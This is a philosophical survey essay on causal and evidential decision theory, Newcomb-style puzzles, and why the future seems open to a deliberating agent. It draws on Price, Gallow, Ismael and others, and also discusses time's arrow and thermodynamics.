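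In 1954 Dummett held that a cause starts a process that leads forward to its effect, so he said that the "Click!" would only "quasi-cause" the absence of a bill. By 1964 he was willing to call such cases backwards causation. The envelopes are the same on both descriptions, but under CDT the man should save his tuppence if the earlier description is right and spend it if the later one is. A defender of CDT has to say which is right, and Price and Liu think she faces a dilemma.

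She might use a test for causation that has nothing to do with rational choice, such as the rule that causes never come after their effects. But then she has to explain why people should always respect that test when they decide what to do. This question rarely comes up in ordinary life, because acting for the sake of earlier events never seems to work. In the "Click!" case it does seem to work, so repeating the rule doesn't explain why she should follow it.

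Alternatively, she might say that causes are, by definition, what it is rational to use as means. Then she can't argue that paying for a "Click!" is irrational *because* it has no effect on the bill, since whether it has an effect depends on whether paying is rational. Price and Liu think that EDT determines whether it is rational. CDT then agrees with EDT in every case on Dummett's later usage, but on his earlier usage the two disagree in strange cases, where we should follow EDT.

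Causalists usually reply that if the man had kept quiet, the envelope would still have contained no bill, and he would have been tuppence richer. Price and Liu answer that this counterfactual is as disputable as the causal claim. In a version of Newcomb's problem that Dummett discussed in the 1980s, the man who opens one box tells the man who opens both that if he had opened only one, the psychologist would already have put more money in it. A causalist will call this backtracking. But that is a reason to dismiss it only if the prediction doesn't depend on the choice, which is the point in dispute.

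The part of the dilemma that defines causes by rational choice has a gap, because Price and Liu presume that only an evidentialist can say what is rational without mentioning causes. Ramsey's rule, that a person deciding treats her decision as irrelevant to the past, doesn't mention causes either, and in Newcomb's problem it recommends taking both boxes. Price and Liu could reply that the rule mentions time instead, and so needs the same defence as the claim that causes come first. That seems right, but then the dilemma depends on how good a defence the causalist can give.

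### Gallow's defence

Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* gives the fullest defence. On his account, the only reason to choose an act is that it would help bring about things the agent wants. Causes should guide choice, on this view, because people choose in order to make a difference, and an act's effects are the difference it makes.

Gallow explains the attraction of EDT as an illusion of control. Suppose you can take the left-hand box or the right-hand one. Both contain $100 if an infallible predictor forecast that you would take the left, and both contain $10 if he forecast the right. According to EDT, you should pay up to $90 for the left-hand box, even though both boxes have the same contents. Gallow suggests watching a friend make this choice when you can see into the boxes. Whatever you see, your friend seems to gain nothing by paying. Your friend controls what it is reasonable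 to believe about how much money is in the boxes, but not the amount itself.

In Gallow's next case, there are two presents under the tree on Christmas Eve, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a decorative sticker to put on one of them, and an oracle who can see the future announces that the present with the sticker will turn out to contain the toy. Santa has already packed the presents, and someone who could see inside them wouldn't think it worth paying to move the sticker, even though the announcement makes it tempting to put it on your own present. Gallow concludes that a causalist should be indifferent about the sticker for the same reason she is indifferent between the boxes.

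This argument is persuasive if the causal facts are already settled, but it can't settle them, because it relies on what the better-informed friend would think. A friend who knew whether you would survive a battle might think, on the same grounds, that you were wasting your money on armour, which is the same bad argument as the one about air raids. The test avoids this mistake only if the friend's extra knowledge is about things you can't affect, and Gallow does restrict it to facts that the agent knows she doesn't control. But an evidentialist who thinks that the choice of box affects the prediction will say that the test doesn't apply.

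Gallow's argument is more convincing when it comes to crystal balls. In another of his cases, a bet on a fair coin costs $50 and pays $150 if the coin lands heads, and an oracle has told you that it will land tails. If CDT used the chances, it would value the bet at 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50, or $25, and recommend a bet you know you will lose. Gallow agrees that this would be terrible advice, but he attributes it to how the calculation handles counterfactuals. If you turn down a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads, people say that you would have won, not that you would have had a 50 per cent chance of winning. They hold the result fixed because the bet has no influence on it. Gallow requires CDT to hold fixed everything that doesn't depend causally on the choice. The bet is then worth −$50, so CDT recommends refusing it.

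The same requirement weakens Price's argument about Satan's coin. Suppose that the agent has a credence *b* that she will bet. Her overall credence in tails is then

0.99*b* + 0.5(1 − *b*)

and since the coin doesn't depend on her bet, CDT can use this figure. Calling tails is better whenever it is above two-thirds, which happens once *b* is above about 0.34. The bet is free, so she can be nearly certain that she will take it. CDT therefore recommends tails whether or not she has the option of not betting, and it can still recommend both boxes in the version that copies Newcomb's problem. Price avoids this result only by leaving the agent without a credence about whether she will bet, as the DARC thesis requires. A causalist who rejects that thesis can trust crystal balls and still take both boxes.

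### Armour for a pauper

News from the future is harder to handle when it concerns an effect of the agent's choice. In a 1982 letter quoted in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* (Bourne and Caddick Bourne 2024), Lewis considered someone who could spend everything she had on armour before a battle. The armour would greatly improve her chances of survival, but she has reliable news from the future that she will survive. The news doesn't include whether she bought the armour. Lewis saw "excellent reasons both ways" and said he had no idea what she should do.

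In Gallow's version, her chance of surviving is 90 per cent with armour and 10 per cent without it. Surviving with her savings is worth 11, surviving without them 10, dying with them 1 and dying without them 0. EDT tells her not to buy the armour, because she is going to survive anyway and may as well keep her money. For CDT, Gallow assumes that if she actually buys the armour, then buying it would lead to what actually happens, and likewise if she doesn't. If she is going to buy it, not buying it would be worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1, or 2. If she isn't, buying it would be worth 0.9 × 10, or 9. With a credence *c* that she will buy it,

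U(buy) = 10*c* + 9(1 − *c*) = 9 + *c*

U(don't buy) = 2*c* + 11(1 − *c*) = 11 − 9*c*

CDT recommends buying if *c* is above 0.2 and not buying if it is below, so it recommends whatever she is already fairly confident of doing.

Gallow thinks this is a defect, since advice about what to do shouldn't depend on what the agent expects to do. But he points out that CDT has the same defect even without news from the future. In a well-known example, Death is waiting in whichever of two cities he predicted a traveller would visit, and CDT always favours the city she is less likely to choose. Gallow also thinks that CDT is right about the value of the armour. If the agent buys it and survives, it very probably saved her life, whereas if she survives without buying it, it would have been a waste of money. Anyone who concludes that she will survive whatever she does is confusing knowing that she will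 survive with her having no influence over it.

Bourne and Caddick Bourne defend causalists in another way. They think neither side in Newcomb's problem can refute the other, because each judges the other by standards the other rejects. Price's evidentialist denies that she would have had an extra $1,000 if she had taken both boxes. But a traditional causalist can deny that he would have been rich if he had taken one, since his opaque box was empty. They add that a causalist could even call heads in spite of Satan's news, and accept sometimes looking absurd. Their point about standards is fair, and it weakens the claim that getting rich settles the matter. But few people would want to ignore the crystal ball, and a causalist who adopts Gallow's version of CDT doesn't have to.

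### A discovery or a change of meaning?

Some of the disagreement is about what "Newcomb's problem" means. In a review titled *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, Gallow notes that Joyce defines the problem so that the choice doesn't influence the prediction. If Price and Liu are right that the choice does influence the prediction, their case isn't a Newcomb problem in Joyce's sense. But whether an actual predictor's forecasts depend on people's choices is determined by how the predictor works, not by the definition. Price suggests testing this by assigning people at random to take one box or both, and seeing whether those assigned to take one box still get rich.

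Suppose the predictor relies on brain scans from the day before. He can't foresee the lot, so the million will be equally common among those who take one box and those who take both, and those who take both will be $1,000 better off. Price accepts this. He thinks an agent should give her own free choice the same conditional probabilities as a random one, so his theory also recommends taking both boxes against any predictor whose success depends on ordinary clues. This assumes that a deliberating agent may treat her choice as independent of its causes, an assumption that also caused difficulty in the smoking lesion case. If she may, both sides agree that her choice doesn't cause the prediction, so the dispute about the meaning of "cause" doesn't arise.

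Now suppose that the predictor is a seer who is right 99 per cent of the time even when people choose by drawing lots. Experimenters would find the million in 99 per cent of the boxes for people whose lot told them to take one box, and in 1 per cent for people whose lot told them to take both. If the seer is responding to the choice and not just to the lot, and nothing earlier influences both the lot and the prediction, then the lot meets Woodward's conditions for an intervention. His theory, which doesn't mention agents, would then also count the choice as a cause of the prediction. Someone who had never heard of the agency theory could discover this fact about a very strange world. CDT would then recommend taking one box, because the choice would affect what was in it.

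Suppose that on each of 400 Christmas Eves, Santa chooses at random whether you or your sister gets the toy, and you toss a coin to decide whose present gets the sticker. On about 200 of them, the toy is in the present with the sticker, and an oracle says so. On those evenings, you get the toy whenever you put the sticker on your own present and never when you put it on your sister's. But over all 400, you get the toy half the time wherever you put the sticker. The correlation appears only because the oracle's announcement picks out the evenings when the sticker and the toy match. Gallow takes Price to be committed to saying that by putting the sticker on your present, you cause Santa to have given you the toy. That changes the meaning of "cause", since the sticker makes no difference to what Santa packs. It is also hard to say that people discover a cause in the case of Satan's coin, because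 Price stipulates that the coin is fair and describes its match with their choices as an unlikely conjunction that someone happens to know about in advance.

An evidentialist can reply that an agent who has heard the oracle knows that this is one of the 200 evenings, and should use everything she knows. That may be a good reason to put the sticker on her own present, but it is a weaker reason to call the sticker a cause, because the same rule would also rule out ordinary causes. For the pauper who knows she will survive, the probability of survival is 1 whether or not she buys the armour, so by the agent-probability test the armour isn't a means of surviving. Yet it raises a soldier's chance of survival from 10 to 90 per cent. An agency theorist can count the armour as a means of surviving by leaving the oracle's news out of the agent's probabilities, but the obvious reason for leaving it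 out is that survival is one of the armour's effects.

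## Why does the future seem open to someone who is deciding?

Unlike a pauper who already knows that she will survive the battle, most people who are deciding think of the past as fixed and the future as open, in the sense that what happens still depends partly on them. It is hard to say what this openness consists of. It doesn't seem to require indeterminism, because tomorrow would look just as open to someone in a deterministic world. It isn't just ignorance either, since people are ignorant of most of the past and don't think of it as open. The philosopher of physics Jenann Ismael looks for the answer in the act of deciding. Her account also bears on a problem for agency theorists, who still need to explain, without using causal ideas, why a person should treat her own act as independent of its causes.

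### Decisions that make themselves true

A person who wants to sketch a building accurately is guided by its shape. Ismael (2007), in *Freedom, Compulsion, and Causation*, argues that this kind of guidance fails when a person represents her own act of representing. A man who says "I promise to come" makes it true that he has promised to come, and he would be just as right if he said "I promise to stay away". A wish to be accurate therefore can't help him choose. Ismael calls such acts performances, and the word "hereby" marks them, as in "I hereby declare" or "I hereby decide". Only the speaker is sure to be right, and only as he speaks. Anyone else can be wrong about what he promised, and so can he when he looks back.

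On Ismael's view, decisions work in the same way. When the woman in the café decides on the doughnut, her decision makes it true that she has decided on it, as it would have if she had decided on a croissant. Her record of seven doughnuts in ten visits can't show that she is wrong, because by deciding she creates better evidence than the record. She therefore answers "Will I have the doughnut?" by asking "Should I have the doughnut?", the same change of question that Moran calls transparency. To answer the second question, she has to ask what would happen if she chose something else, and Ismael thinks this is where people need causal information.

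In one of her examples, a weather forecaster announces rain and the head of the central bank announces a rise in interest rates. Someone who only wants to know what will happen can treat the two announcements alike, if they are equally reliable. But for someone deciding what to do, it matters that sacking the forecaster won't keep the rain away, while sacking the banker might well prevent the rise in rates.

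Ismael's claim covers only the decision, not the act that follows it. A decision to raise an arm nearly always leads to a raised arm, a decision to cook a delicious risotto succeeds less often, and one person's decision to save the developing world hardly ever does. How often a decision leads to the intended act or result is an ordinary factual question. A woman who has kept 30 per cent of her exercise resolutions can make it true that she has resolved to run a marathon, but her credence that she will do the training can stay at 0.3. Ismael's argument therefore supports only a narrow version of the DARC thesis, about predicting one's own decisions.

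Ismael uses the argument to qualify a remark of Pearl's. An experimenter treats her apparatus as a system and herself as something outside it that can intervene. Pearl points out that if a model covers the whole universe, nothing is left outside it to intervene, so interventions disappear, and causality with them. Ismael accepts this for a being who views the universe from outside. But a person inside it, whose picture of the world includes her own activity, has to supply her decision herself, because aiming for accuracy doesn't determine which decision to put in the picture. From her own standpoint the decision is a free variable, even if the laws are deterministic and an outside observer could calculate it. Ismael thinks this captures what Ramsey meant by an "ultimate contingency".

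To learn about causes, a person needs to have a free variable and to see what follows from it. Ismael imagines a parent in a video arcade who is idly moving a hand on a console and notices that the movements control some of the action on the screen. By experimenting with the knobs and pedals, the parent learns what they do and starts playing the game. Ismael suggests that this cycle of acting and watching also produces the feeling that a cause compels its effect. She thinks people are mistaken when they extend that feeling to the laws of physics and imagine the early universe forcing them to act.

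### Interference

Ismael then turned from causation to time in "Decision and the Open Future" (2012). According to the *Determinism, Free Will* page of her website, she tries there to find the source of the image of an open future and see whether it has any "literal content". Her answer in *The Open Universe* covers much more than decisions. She starts from the physicist Roger Penrose's view that the hardest of time's arrows to understand is the feeling that possibilities keep turning into facts. People looking across a valley think of the far side as already there and coming into view, but most people don't think of next year that way.

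Suppose that programmers give a computer everything anyone knows and ask it, "Is the answer you are about to display 'no'?" If it displays "no", the correct answer was "yes", and vice versa. Another computer could answer correctly about this display, and so could this one at any other time. More information wouldn't help, because the question is about the answer the computer gives to it.

Ismael uses the term "interference" for cases in which a representation affects the fact it represents, so that nobody can settle the fact independently of the representation. In her *Author Response to Commentaries* (2024), she contrasts interference with two more familiar obstacles to knowledge.

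| | Example | The fact in question |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | A wall blocks someone's view | It is there, but she can't see it |
| Disturbance | Someone opens the fridge to check whether the light is on | It was there until she opened the door |
| Interference | An election forecast changes how people vote | It depends partly on the forecast |

To distinguish kinds of interference, let g(p) be what will happen if someone represents the outcome as p. The representation is accurate if g(p) = p.

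- For an eclipse, g(p) is the same whatever p is. There is one accurate answer, and evidence leads to it.
- A switch might be wired to do the opposite of whatever anyone predicts to it. Then g(up) = down and g(down) = up, so no prediction is accurate. Ismael calls this negative interference.
- For a decision, g(p) = p for every option, so every answer is accurate. This is positive interference.

Many cases lie in between. Suppose a candidate's supporters grow complacent when she is ahead, so that a published forecast of a vote share p leads to an actual share of 0.6 − 0.2p. The forecast affects the result, but 0.5 is the only accurate forecast, and a pollster who knows how voters react can find it. So truth can still be a useful guide when a forecast interferes with the result. Aiming for truth leaves a choice between answers only when more than one of them would turn out right.

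Ismael explains the openness of the future mainly by negative interference, which means that a person can use any prediction about her own conduct as a reason to do something else. For example, someone settles on the cautious option after a sleepless night over a big decision. When her partner says, "Oh, I knew you'd do that", she angrily does the opposite. This kind of influence is strongest over her own voluntary movements and fades with distance, so her decisions won't change when an eclipse happens. But it has no sharp boundary, because other people see what she does and react to it.

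The physicist Carlo Rovelli thinks readers may make too much of the paradoxes. He argues in his *Comment on Jenann Ismael's "The Open Universe"* that a programmer who tells a computer to display "yes" if it displays "no" has given it contradictory instructions. He thinks the future would look open even without such cases, because a person's knowledge is a physical part of what determines her actions. Ismael agrees, and says she used the paradox because it shows interference in its purest form. Rovelli also responds to the charge that the explanation is circular, since agents who care about shaping the future may seem to assume that it is open. He replies that natural selection can produce creatures that pursue goals even in a deterministic world, so the explanation doesn't have to start from openness.

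### A chess program works out its next move

Chess is a good test case because both players have full information about the board. Suppose a deterministic program is playing White and must compute how the game will go. For a game between two other machines, even machines running the same program, it could compute each move in turn. In its own game, it gets stuck at its first move because it hasn't yet decided what to play, and the calculation that would reveal the move is the same one that chooses it. White has 20 legal first moves, and if the program represents itself as deciding on any one of them, the representation will be true. The same difficulty recurs at each of White's later turns, because Black's reply depends on White's first move and White's second move depends on Black's reply.

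Rovelli writes that the future is open "in a very literal sense" for such a computer. While it is choosing, it compares a set of possible continuations, and this comparison helps determine which one happens.

Ismael also uses the two players to illustrate agent-relative probabilities. Although both have the same information about the position, she thinks they should assign different probabilities to future moves and update them differently. Black should predict White's moves from past regularities and correct the predictions as the game goes on. White should use its deliberations to steer the game towards a win, not to forecast its own moves.

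In *On Explaining Temporally Asymmetric Experiences*, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2023) argue that no finite machine can predict itself in full detail by running a model of its own program. White would need an extra part to hold the model, and since that part could affect what White does, the model would have to include it too. That would require another part, and so on without end. White's quickest way to discover its move is to go through the process of choosing it.

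Ismael shows that White would be right whichever of the 20 moves it decided on, which can be true even though it will decide on one in particular. This is weaker than showing that all 20 moves are compatible with White's information. She allows White complete information about its own physical state, and in a deterministic world that state, together with the other relevant facts and the laws, is compatible with only one move. White can treat the 20 moves as open because it has to compare them in order to choose, not because its information is compatible with all of them.

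### Is a free variable an intervention?

An agency theorist needs the agent to treat her decision as independent of its causes, and this doesn't follow from the agent having to supply the decision herself. Suppose that everyone who grew up in Berlin orders the doughnut and nobody else does. The woman in the café can then form two consistent pictures of the world, one in which she grew up in Berlin and orders the doughnut, and another in which she grew up elsewhere and orders the croissant. To treat her order as an intervention, she would have to keep her childhood the same in both pictures. Whichever order she decides on, it will be true that she decided on it, but this gives her no reason to hold her childhood fixed.

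The diagram of a decision in *The Open Universe* doesn't supply the reason either. In this diagram, part of the agent's history affects her act only through her decision, while factors such as mood, hunger and strength of will can bypass the decision. Once she has decided, that part of her history no longer helps predict the act, because the decision screens it off. She therefore has good reason to ignore evidence about what she will decide. But her decision may still be evidence about her history. Once the woman knows what she has decided, her childhood can become irrelevant to predicting her order, but her decision is still a sign of where she grew up.

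When Ismael describes decisions as "lifted out of the causal order", she therefore claims more than follows from their being self-fulfilling. This gap matters little in her 2007 paper, where she assumes an interventionist account of causation and asks why people need causal information, but anyone who wanted to derive causation from deliberation would have to fill it. In her later papers, she uses physics to explain why the past is independent of present decisions, though Price considers this explanation incomplete.

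### Decisions and beliefs

Ismael borrows an example from Velleman, whose idea of epistemic freedom Joyce took up. A doctor tells a nurse, "You will now take the patient to the X-ray room." The statement describes what the nurse will do and also makes the nurse more likely to do it. On Velleman's view, an intention does the same for the person who has it.

Fernandes, in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, compares three explanations of why people seem free when they deliberate. All three rely on a gap between an agent's evidence and her decision. Velleman fills the gap with a belief about the act, whereas Joyce and Ismael fill it with a belief about the decision. For example, Velleman's version seems to require a would-be marathon runner to believe that she will do the training, despite her poor record. Ismael's version only requires her to believe that she has resolved to do it.

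Fernandes thinks that both versions face serious problems because they identify decisions with beliefs. Many self-fulfilling beliefs aren't decisions. One of Ismael's examples of positive interference is a man whose insecurity about keeping a lover drives her away. If he had been confident, she might have stayed, so either belief could have come true. But he hasn't decided to lose her, and his future may not seem open to him. Kavka's toxin puzzle raises a different doubt. A man who can see that he will have no reason to drink the toxin tomorrow may tell himself "I hereby decide to drink it" and still not have decided. Deciding seems to require some reason for the act, and declaring a decision doesn't provide one.

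Elizabeth Anscombe drew attention to this role of reasons in 1957. "I am going to be sick" is usually a prediction, which the speaker would defend with evidence. "I am going to take a walk" usually expresses an intention, which the speaker would defend with reasons for walking. Ratoff (2024), defending *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, denies that predictions and intentions are fundamentally different. He holds that intentions are beliefs about what one will do, and that practical reasoning is just predicting one's own acts from evidence, with truth as the aim. If Ismael is right, aiming at truth gives no basis for choosing between two decisions that would each make themselves true. Ratoff also has to explain how someone with a bad record can decide to do better.

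Even if decisions aren't beliefs, people need beliefs about the future in order to decide. Torre, in *Future-Directed Counterfactuals, Practical Reasoning, and the Open Future*, finds an apparent circularity, because people use these beliefs as premises for deciding what to do but also help to shape the future. A walker deciding whether to take an umbrella can use "It will rain at four" as a premise. She can't use "I will be wet at four" in the same way, since that depends on whether she takes the umbrella. But she can use "If I leave it behind, I'll get wet", which she can accept before she knows what she will do. Ramsey's man with the cake relied on the same kind of conditional.

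### Unstable beliefs and unstable facts

Besides explaining why the future seems open, Ismael claims that while someone wavers over a difficult decision, the future itself "hangs in the balance", and not just that person's representation of it. She quotes the philosopher Zijian Zhu's objection that she slides from "instability of representations to representations of instability". People often change their minds about fixed facts, so a person's view of tomorrow might change even if tomorrow is fixed.

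In reply, Ismael compares a detective with a patient. The detective suspects a robber, then the husband, then the butler, but these suspicions don't affect who committed the crime. The patient lies awake choosing between a lifetime of medicine and a risky operation. Her view of whether she will have the operation also keeps changing, but whether she has it depends on what she finally decides. Ismael concludes that the patient can't treat the outcome as fixed independently of what she thinks, since her thinking helps produce it.

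This is a real difference, but Zhu could accept it and still hold that there is one fact about whether the patient has the operation, and that the patient's wavering is among its causes. Ismael grants that whatever happens, happens, and denies that time itself flows. She doesn't see what else "fixed" could mean when it isn't relative to anyone. Ismael therefore defends a form of openness for the patient while she is deciding. A friend who can't influence the decision could reasonably treat the same operation as something to predict.

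Zhu also worries that Ismael's argument would make the past unstable. Ismael uses traces of past events to explain why present decisions don't affect those events, and Zhu points out that traces can disappear. Ismael replies that a trace doesn't have to be a preserved object, as long as some physically possible process could recover the information from the present state of the world.

Ismael's other argument against treating openness as mere ignorance comes from relativity. Nothing travels faster than light, so a person may later be affected by events that couldn't have affected her yet. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller cite a Larry Niven story in which the core of the galaxy has exploded, but the sky over the Earth looks normal because no sign of the explosion can arrive before the radiation. Even someone who knew everything that could have reached her so far couldn't deduce her whole future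 from it. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller doubt that this explains why the future seems open, since nobody could collect and process even the local information. Rovelli agrees that there are many other obstacles to prediction, and adds that the puzzle about determinism would return inside a perfectly sealed box. Ismael replies that she was making only a technical point, against the view that the past has already fixed the future and people just don't know how. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller's objection still seems right, because people thought of the future as open long before anyone had heard of relativity.

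### Forecasting your own decision

Braddon-Mitchell and Miller accept that a process of deliberation can't predict its own outcome, but point out that other processes can predict it. Pippa works in Michigan and is considering a job in Hong Kong. While she gathers information and weighs it, her friend Janet is sure that Pippa will stay. Janet's prediction doesn't affect the outcome as long as she keeps it to herself. When Pippa takes a break from deliberating, she too is sure that she will stay. She then goes back to deliberating and eventually decides to stay.

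They suggest that one process in Pippa's mind deliberates while another predicts the result without influencing it. If minds work like this, the deliberating process cannot predict the decision, but the person as a whole can. Pippa can then regard her own deliberation as she would any other natural process, so it is less clear why her future should seem open.

Ismael replies that prediction doesn't threaten openness, because she can act on any prediction she hears, including her own. Her husband can predict what she will order in a restaurant, and she can predict her own behavior in many ways. Other people may have to keep their forecasts secret so that she doesn't act on them, and whether a forecast is right depends on what she does.

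A weather forecast is also right or wrong because of what the weather does, so this dependence doesn't set decisions apart. The ability to overturn a forecast is more distinctive, but the contrary switch has it too, and nothing seems open or closed to a switch. Unlike the switch, Pippa compares her options and could count the forecast as a reason for or against one of them. She can do this while correctly predicting that she will stay, which counts against Ismael's stronger claim, in *The Open Universe*, that the potential for negative interference prevents people from treating the future as something they could know. The openness that remains comes from having options to compare, and Pippa has those whether or not she knows which one she will choose.

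### What people believe about the future

Braddon-Mitchell and Miller would like to know whether people who can observe their own deliberation dispassionately also experience time differently, and Ismael welcomes the idea. Surveys so far have mostly asked people what kind of world they think they live in. *Our Naïve Representation of Time and of the Open Future* (Hodroj, Latham and Miller 2023) described two universes in which a woman called Katie decides to have coffee with her breakfast. In the first, earlier events completely cause her decision, while in the second she might have decided differently even if everything before it had been the same. Of 124 participants, 76 (61.3 per cent) judged the second universe to be more like ours.

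This modest majority came from a heavily filtered sample. The researchers recruited 856 people and excluded 732, including 579 who failed comprehension questions. In a second experiment, also with 124 participants after exclusions, 70.2 per cent agreed with a character who argued that future events could exist without being determined. So most of them didn't think that an already existing future must rule out other ways things could have gone.

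Hodroj and colleagues also report an earlier study in which 66 per cent of people judged that at least some statements about the future aren't yet true or false. In another, 87 per cent judged that people's actions result from their deliberations, so that they would have acted differently if they had deliberated differently. This second belief has the most support, is compatible with determinism and is closest to Ismael's account. But it is already a belief about what would have happened otherwise, so its popularity doesn't show whether people get the idea of what would have happened otherwise from deliberating or already have it when they deliberate.

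## Why can we affect the future but not the past?

People's options always concern the future. A patient can have an operation for the sake of her health next month, but not her health last month. This difference is hard to find in the basic laws of physics. Bertrand Russell argued in 1912 that those laws relate the state of a whole system at one time to its state at other times, and that in the respects that matter here they work equally well in both directions. They don't distinguish causes from effects. Correlations also run both ways. As Fernandes observes in *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, afternoon rain is evidence of morning clouds as well as evening puddles.

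Physicists trace most everyday differences between past and future to entropy, roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements produce the same large-scale state. In a simple model, a box holds 100 gas particles, 80 of them in the left half, and at each step one particle picked at random changes sides. One step from now, the left half will hold 79 particles with probability 0.8 and 81 with probability 0.2, so the gas will probably spread out. But someone who knows only that the box has been running for a long time should assign the same probabilities to those counts one step ago. This implies that the gas was probably more spread out in the past too, which isn't how real gases behave.

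The remedy is to add a fact about the beginning. If all 100 particles were on the left 26 steps ago, the most likely number on the left one step ago was 81. The Past Hypothesis is the corresponding assumption about the universe, that it began in a state of very low entropy. The increase in entropy since then is called the thermodynamic gradient. Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that the gradient helps to explain why causes come before their effects, but they disagree about whether the explanation must also refer to agents.

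### The doughnut in both directions

In Ismael's account, someone who walks across a sandy beach can expect to leave footprints, and an intelligent agent chooses her acts with such results in mind. Price agrees that this explains how people affect the future. But a walk on the beach is also evidence of earlier events, such as a journey to the coast, and Price thinks Ismael hasn't explained why nobody walks on a beach in order to have travelled there.

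His own answer is that people deliberate before they act, and that this breaks the correlations between their acts and earlier events. His example is a Berlin childhood and a later craving for doughnuts. To find out whether one causes the other, he imagines an agent producing each in turn and asks whether the correlation survives. Suppose that the café's figures hold for the craving too, that half of the people grew up in Berlin, and that children raised there by deliberate choice develop the craving as often as anyone else raised there.

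| | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| An onlooker learns whether someone has the craving: chance of a Berlin childhood | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| An experimenter decides whether someone has the craving: chance of a Berlin childhood | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| An onlooker learns whether someone grew up in Berlin: chance of the craving | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| A parent decides whether a child grows up in Berlin: chance of the craving | 0.8 | 0.2 |

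When a parent chooses to raise a child in Berlin, the deliberation comes before the childhood and leaves the link between the childhood and the later craving intact. But if an experimenter induces the craving in an adult, that act replaces whatever would normally have come before the craving, which breaks its link to the childhood. The childhood therefore causes the craving, not the reverse.

Price says only that there is "no guarantee" of a Berlin childhood before an induced craving. The figures of 0.5 are right only if the experimenter also chooses subjects without regard to where they grew up. If she mostly picked people with Berlin accents, the correlation would return. She can avoid this by drawing lots, but the woman in the café is choosing for herself, and her childhood may influence what she orders. Price replies that the correlation would fail for someone who ordered the doughnut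 in order to have had a Berlin childhood, presumably because a person with that motive isn't acting on a childhood taste. This doesn't help with a woman who just orders what she fancies. The timing of deliberation therefore explains which correlations a choice could break, but whether the choice does break them depends on whether it is independent of its own causes. The smoking lesion case raised the same difficulty.

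*How causation is rooted into thermodynamics* (2022) suggests that an act's independence from its past comes from treating the intervening agent as free, which means disregarding some of the physical details that lead to her act. A link between the act and its past may run through those details, in which case the description omits it. This explains why people find it natural to treat their acts as independent of the past, but the link can still exist.

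### Trees and angels

Price's explanation makes sense only if agents differ from creatures that merely watch. Dummett had described such creatures in the paper that introduced the dancing chief. His intelligent trees can observe the world and talk to one another but can't intervene. He imagined them watching a world in which ordinary processes run backwards. A sapling shrinks to a pip, and an apple forms around the pip out of material from the soil. The apple starts to roll, bounces a few times, then leaps up and attaches itself to a branch. Nothing about the apple's earlier state explains why it began to roll at that moment or in that direction, so the trees would do better to explain its movements by what happens later.

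Dummett concluded that mere observers, such as the intelligent trees he imagined, could have some concept of cause and could discover which way causes run. He thought that the full concept depends on agency, because people could form causal beliefs only by starting with cases in which the cause is their own voluntary act. Price uses the trees to show that observing and acting are different, but the example also helps his opponents, because the trees discover a direction in the world's processes without ever deliberating. Price can reply that the trees have only a direction of explanation, since they never do one thing for the sake of another. He would then concede that part of what people mean by the direction of causation doesn't come from deliberation.

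Trees do little, so Price also imagines angels, adapted from Wim Wenders's film *Wings of Desire*. Each angel sits on a Berliner's shoulder and tries to predict what that person will do, without wanting any particular outcome. Price then supposes that an angel's predictions disturb the Berliner in ways the angel can't foresee, so that some predictions undermine themselves, which is interference in Ismael's sense. Finally, he imagines a mind related to its own body as an angel is to its Berliner. This mind represents itself, and its predictions interfere with what happens, but it makes no choices and has no sense of controlling the future. Price suggests that severe depression may come close to this.

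Ismael accepts that representing oneself isn't enough for deliberation, which she describes as the strategic use of interference. She uses "agent" in a thinner sense that includes anything that does something, even a rock. She adds that some meditation experts advise people to observe their thoughts without trying to control them. The angels therefore reveal little disagreement between her and Price about what an agent is, but the two philosophers still disagree about how much of the difference between past and future depends on agents.

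### Agents facing the other way

In 1993 Menzies and Price thought that agents with different abilities would probably still recognize the same causal relations. They thought only creatures that couldn't act at all, like the trees, would have a different view of causation. Price later changed his mind, and in *Causal Perspectivalism* (2005) he argues that causal concepts depend on their user's situation, and that a creature in a different situation would apply the same concepts to different things.

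His main example is a community of agents in a region of the universe where entropy increases in the opposite direction to ours. They would remember what we call later events and deliberate about what we call earlier ones. Suppose one of them could somehow act on the people of Berlin. By our reckoning, she would deliberate after the craving. If this broke the craving's links to what comes later and left its links to what came before, the table's two rows about choosing would swap figures. The chance of a Berlin childhood would be 0.8 if she produced the craving and 0.2 if she prevented it, whereas choosing the childhood would make no difference to the craving. Using the same test as we do, she would conclude that the craving causes the childhood.

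Price compares the disagreement with the word "foreigner". People on both sides of a border mean the same thing by it, but each side applies it to people on the other, and neither is mistaken. Foreigners are real, and there are facts to discover about them, but who counts as one depends on who is speaking. Price thinks the direction of causation is like this, and that no neutral standpoint would show our direction to be the correct one.

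He also gives the more familiar example of a patient who dies for lack of antibiotics. People don't usually blame a stranger in a distant city who could have brought some. Woodward accepts that such judgements depend on what people regard as a serious possibility. In Price's terms, people treat the stranger's behaviour as a fixture. The example shows that people's assumptions affect which causes they pick out, but it gives little support to the claim about direction, since nobody thinks the patient's death caused the stranger to stay at home.

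Price's argument requires only agents whose direction is opposite to ours but the same as that of their surroundings. He also imagines an agent whose direction is opposite to that of the world she acts on, such as someone who intervenes in a simulation where entropy decreases as her own time passes. Ismael's reply is mainly about agents of this second kind.

She objects that Price treats the agent as something added to the world from outside. If we regard agents as physical systems, she thinks, they have two reasons to share the direction of their surroundings. Any system that gathers and uses information has to dissipate energy, so it has to operate in the direction of the gradient. Deliberation also evolved to exploit records, which the gradient helps make available. In her words, "The connection between the arrows is physical not conceptual." She is agnostic about Price's claim that "the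 future" just means the direction in which we deliberate, and isn't sure that anything depends on it.

Much of this is compatible with Price's view. He agrees that the match is no accident, because agents depend on the gradient for their existence. Ismael came to see the point of his emphasis, which is partly to stop people from reading their own direction into the world and partly to leave room for theories of quantum mechanics in which influence also runs backwards. But in *Reflections on the asymmetry of causation*, Ismael (2023) argues that, given an interventionist account of causation, the gradient gives rise to an objective asymmetry that underlies the causal one. On that view, a region with the opposite gradient would have its own direction of causation, and its inhabitants would be right about it. Price would reach the same conclusion by considering the region's agents.

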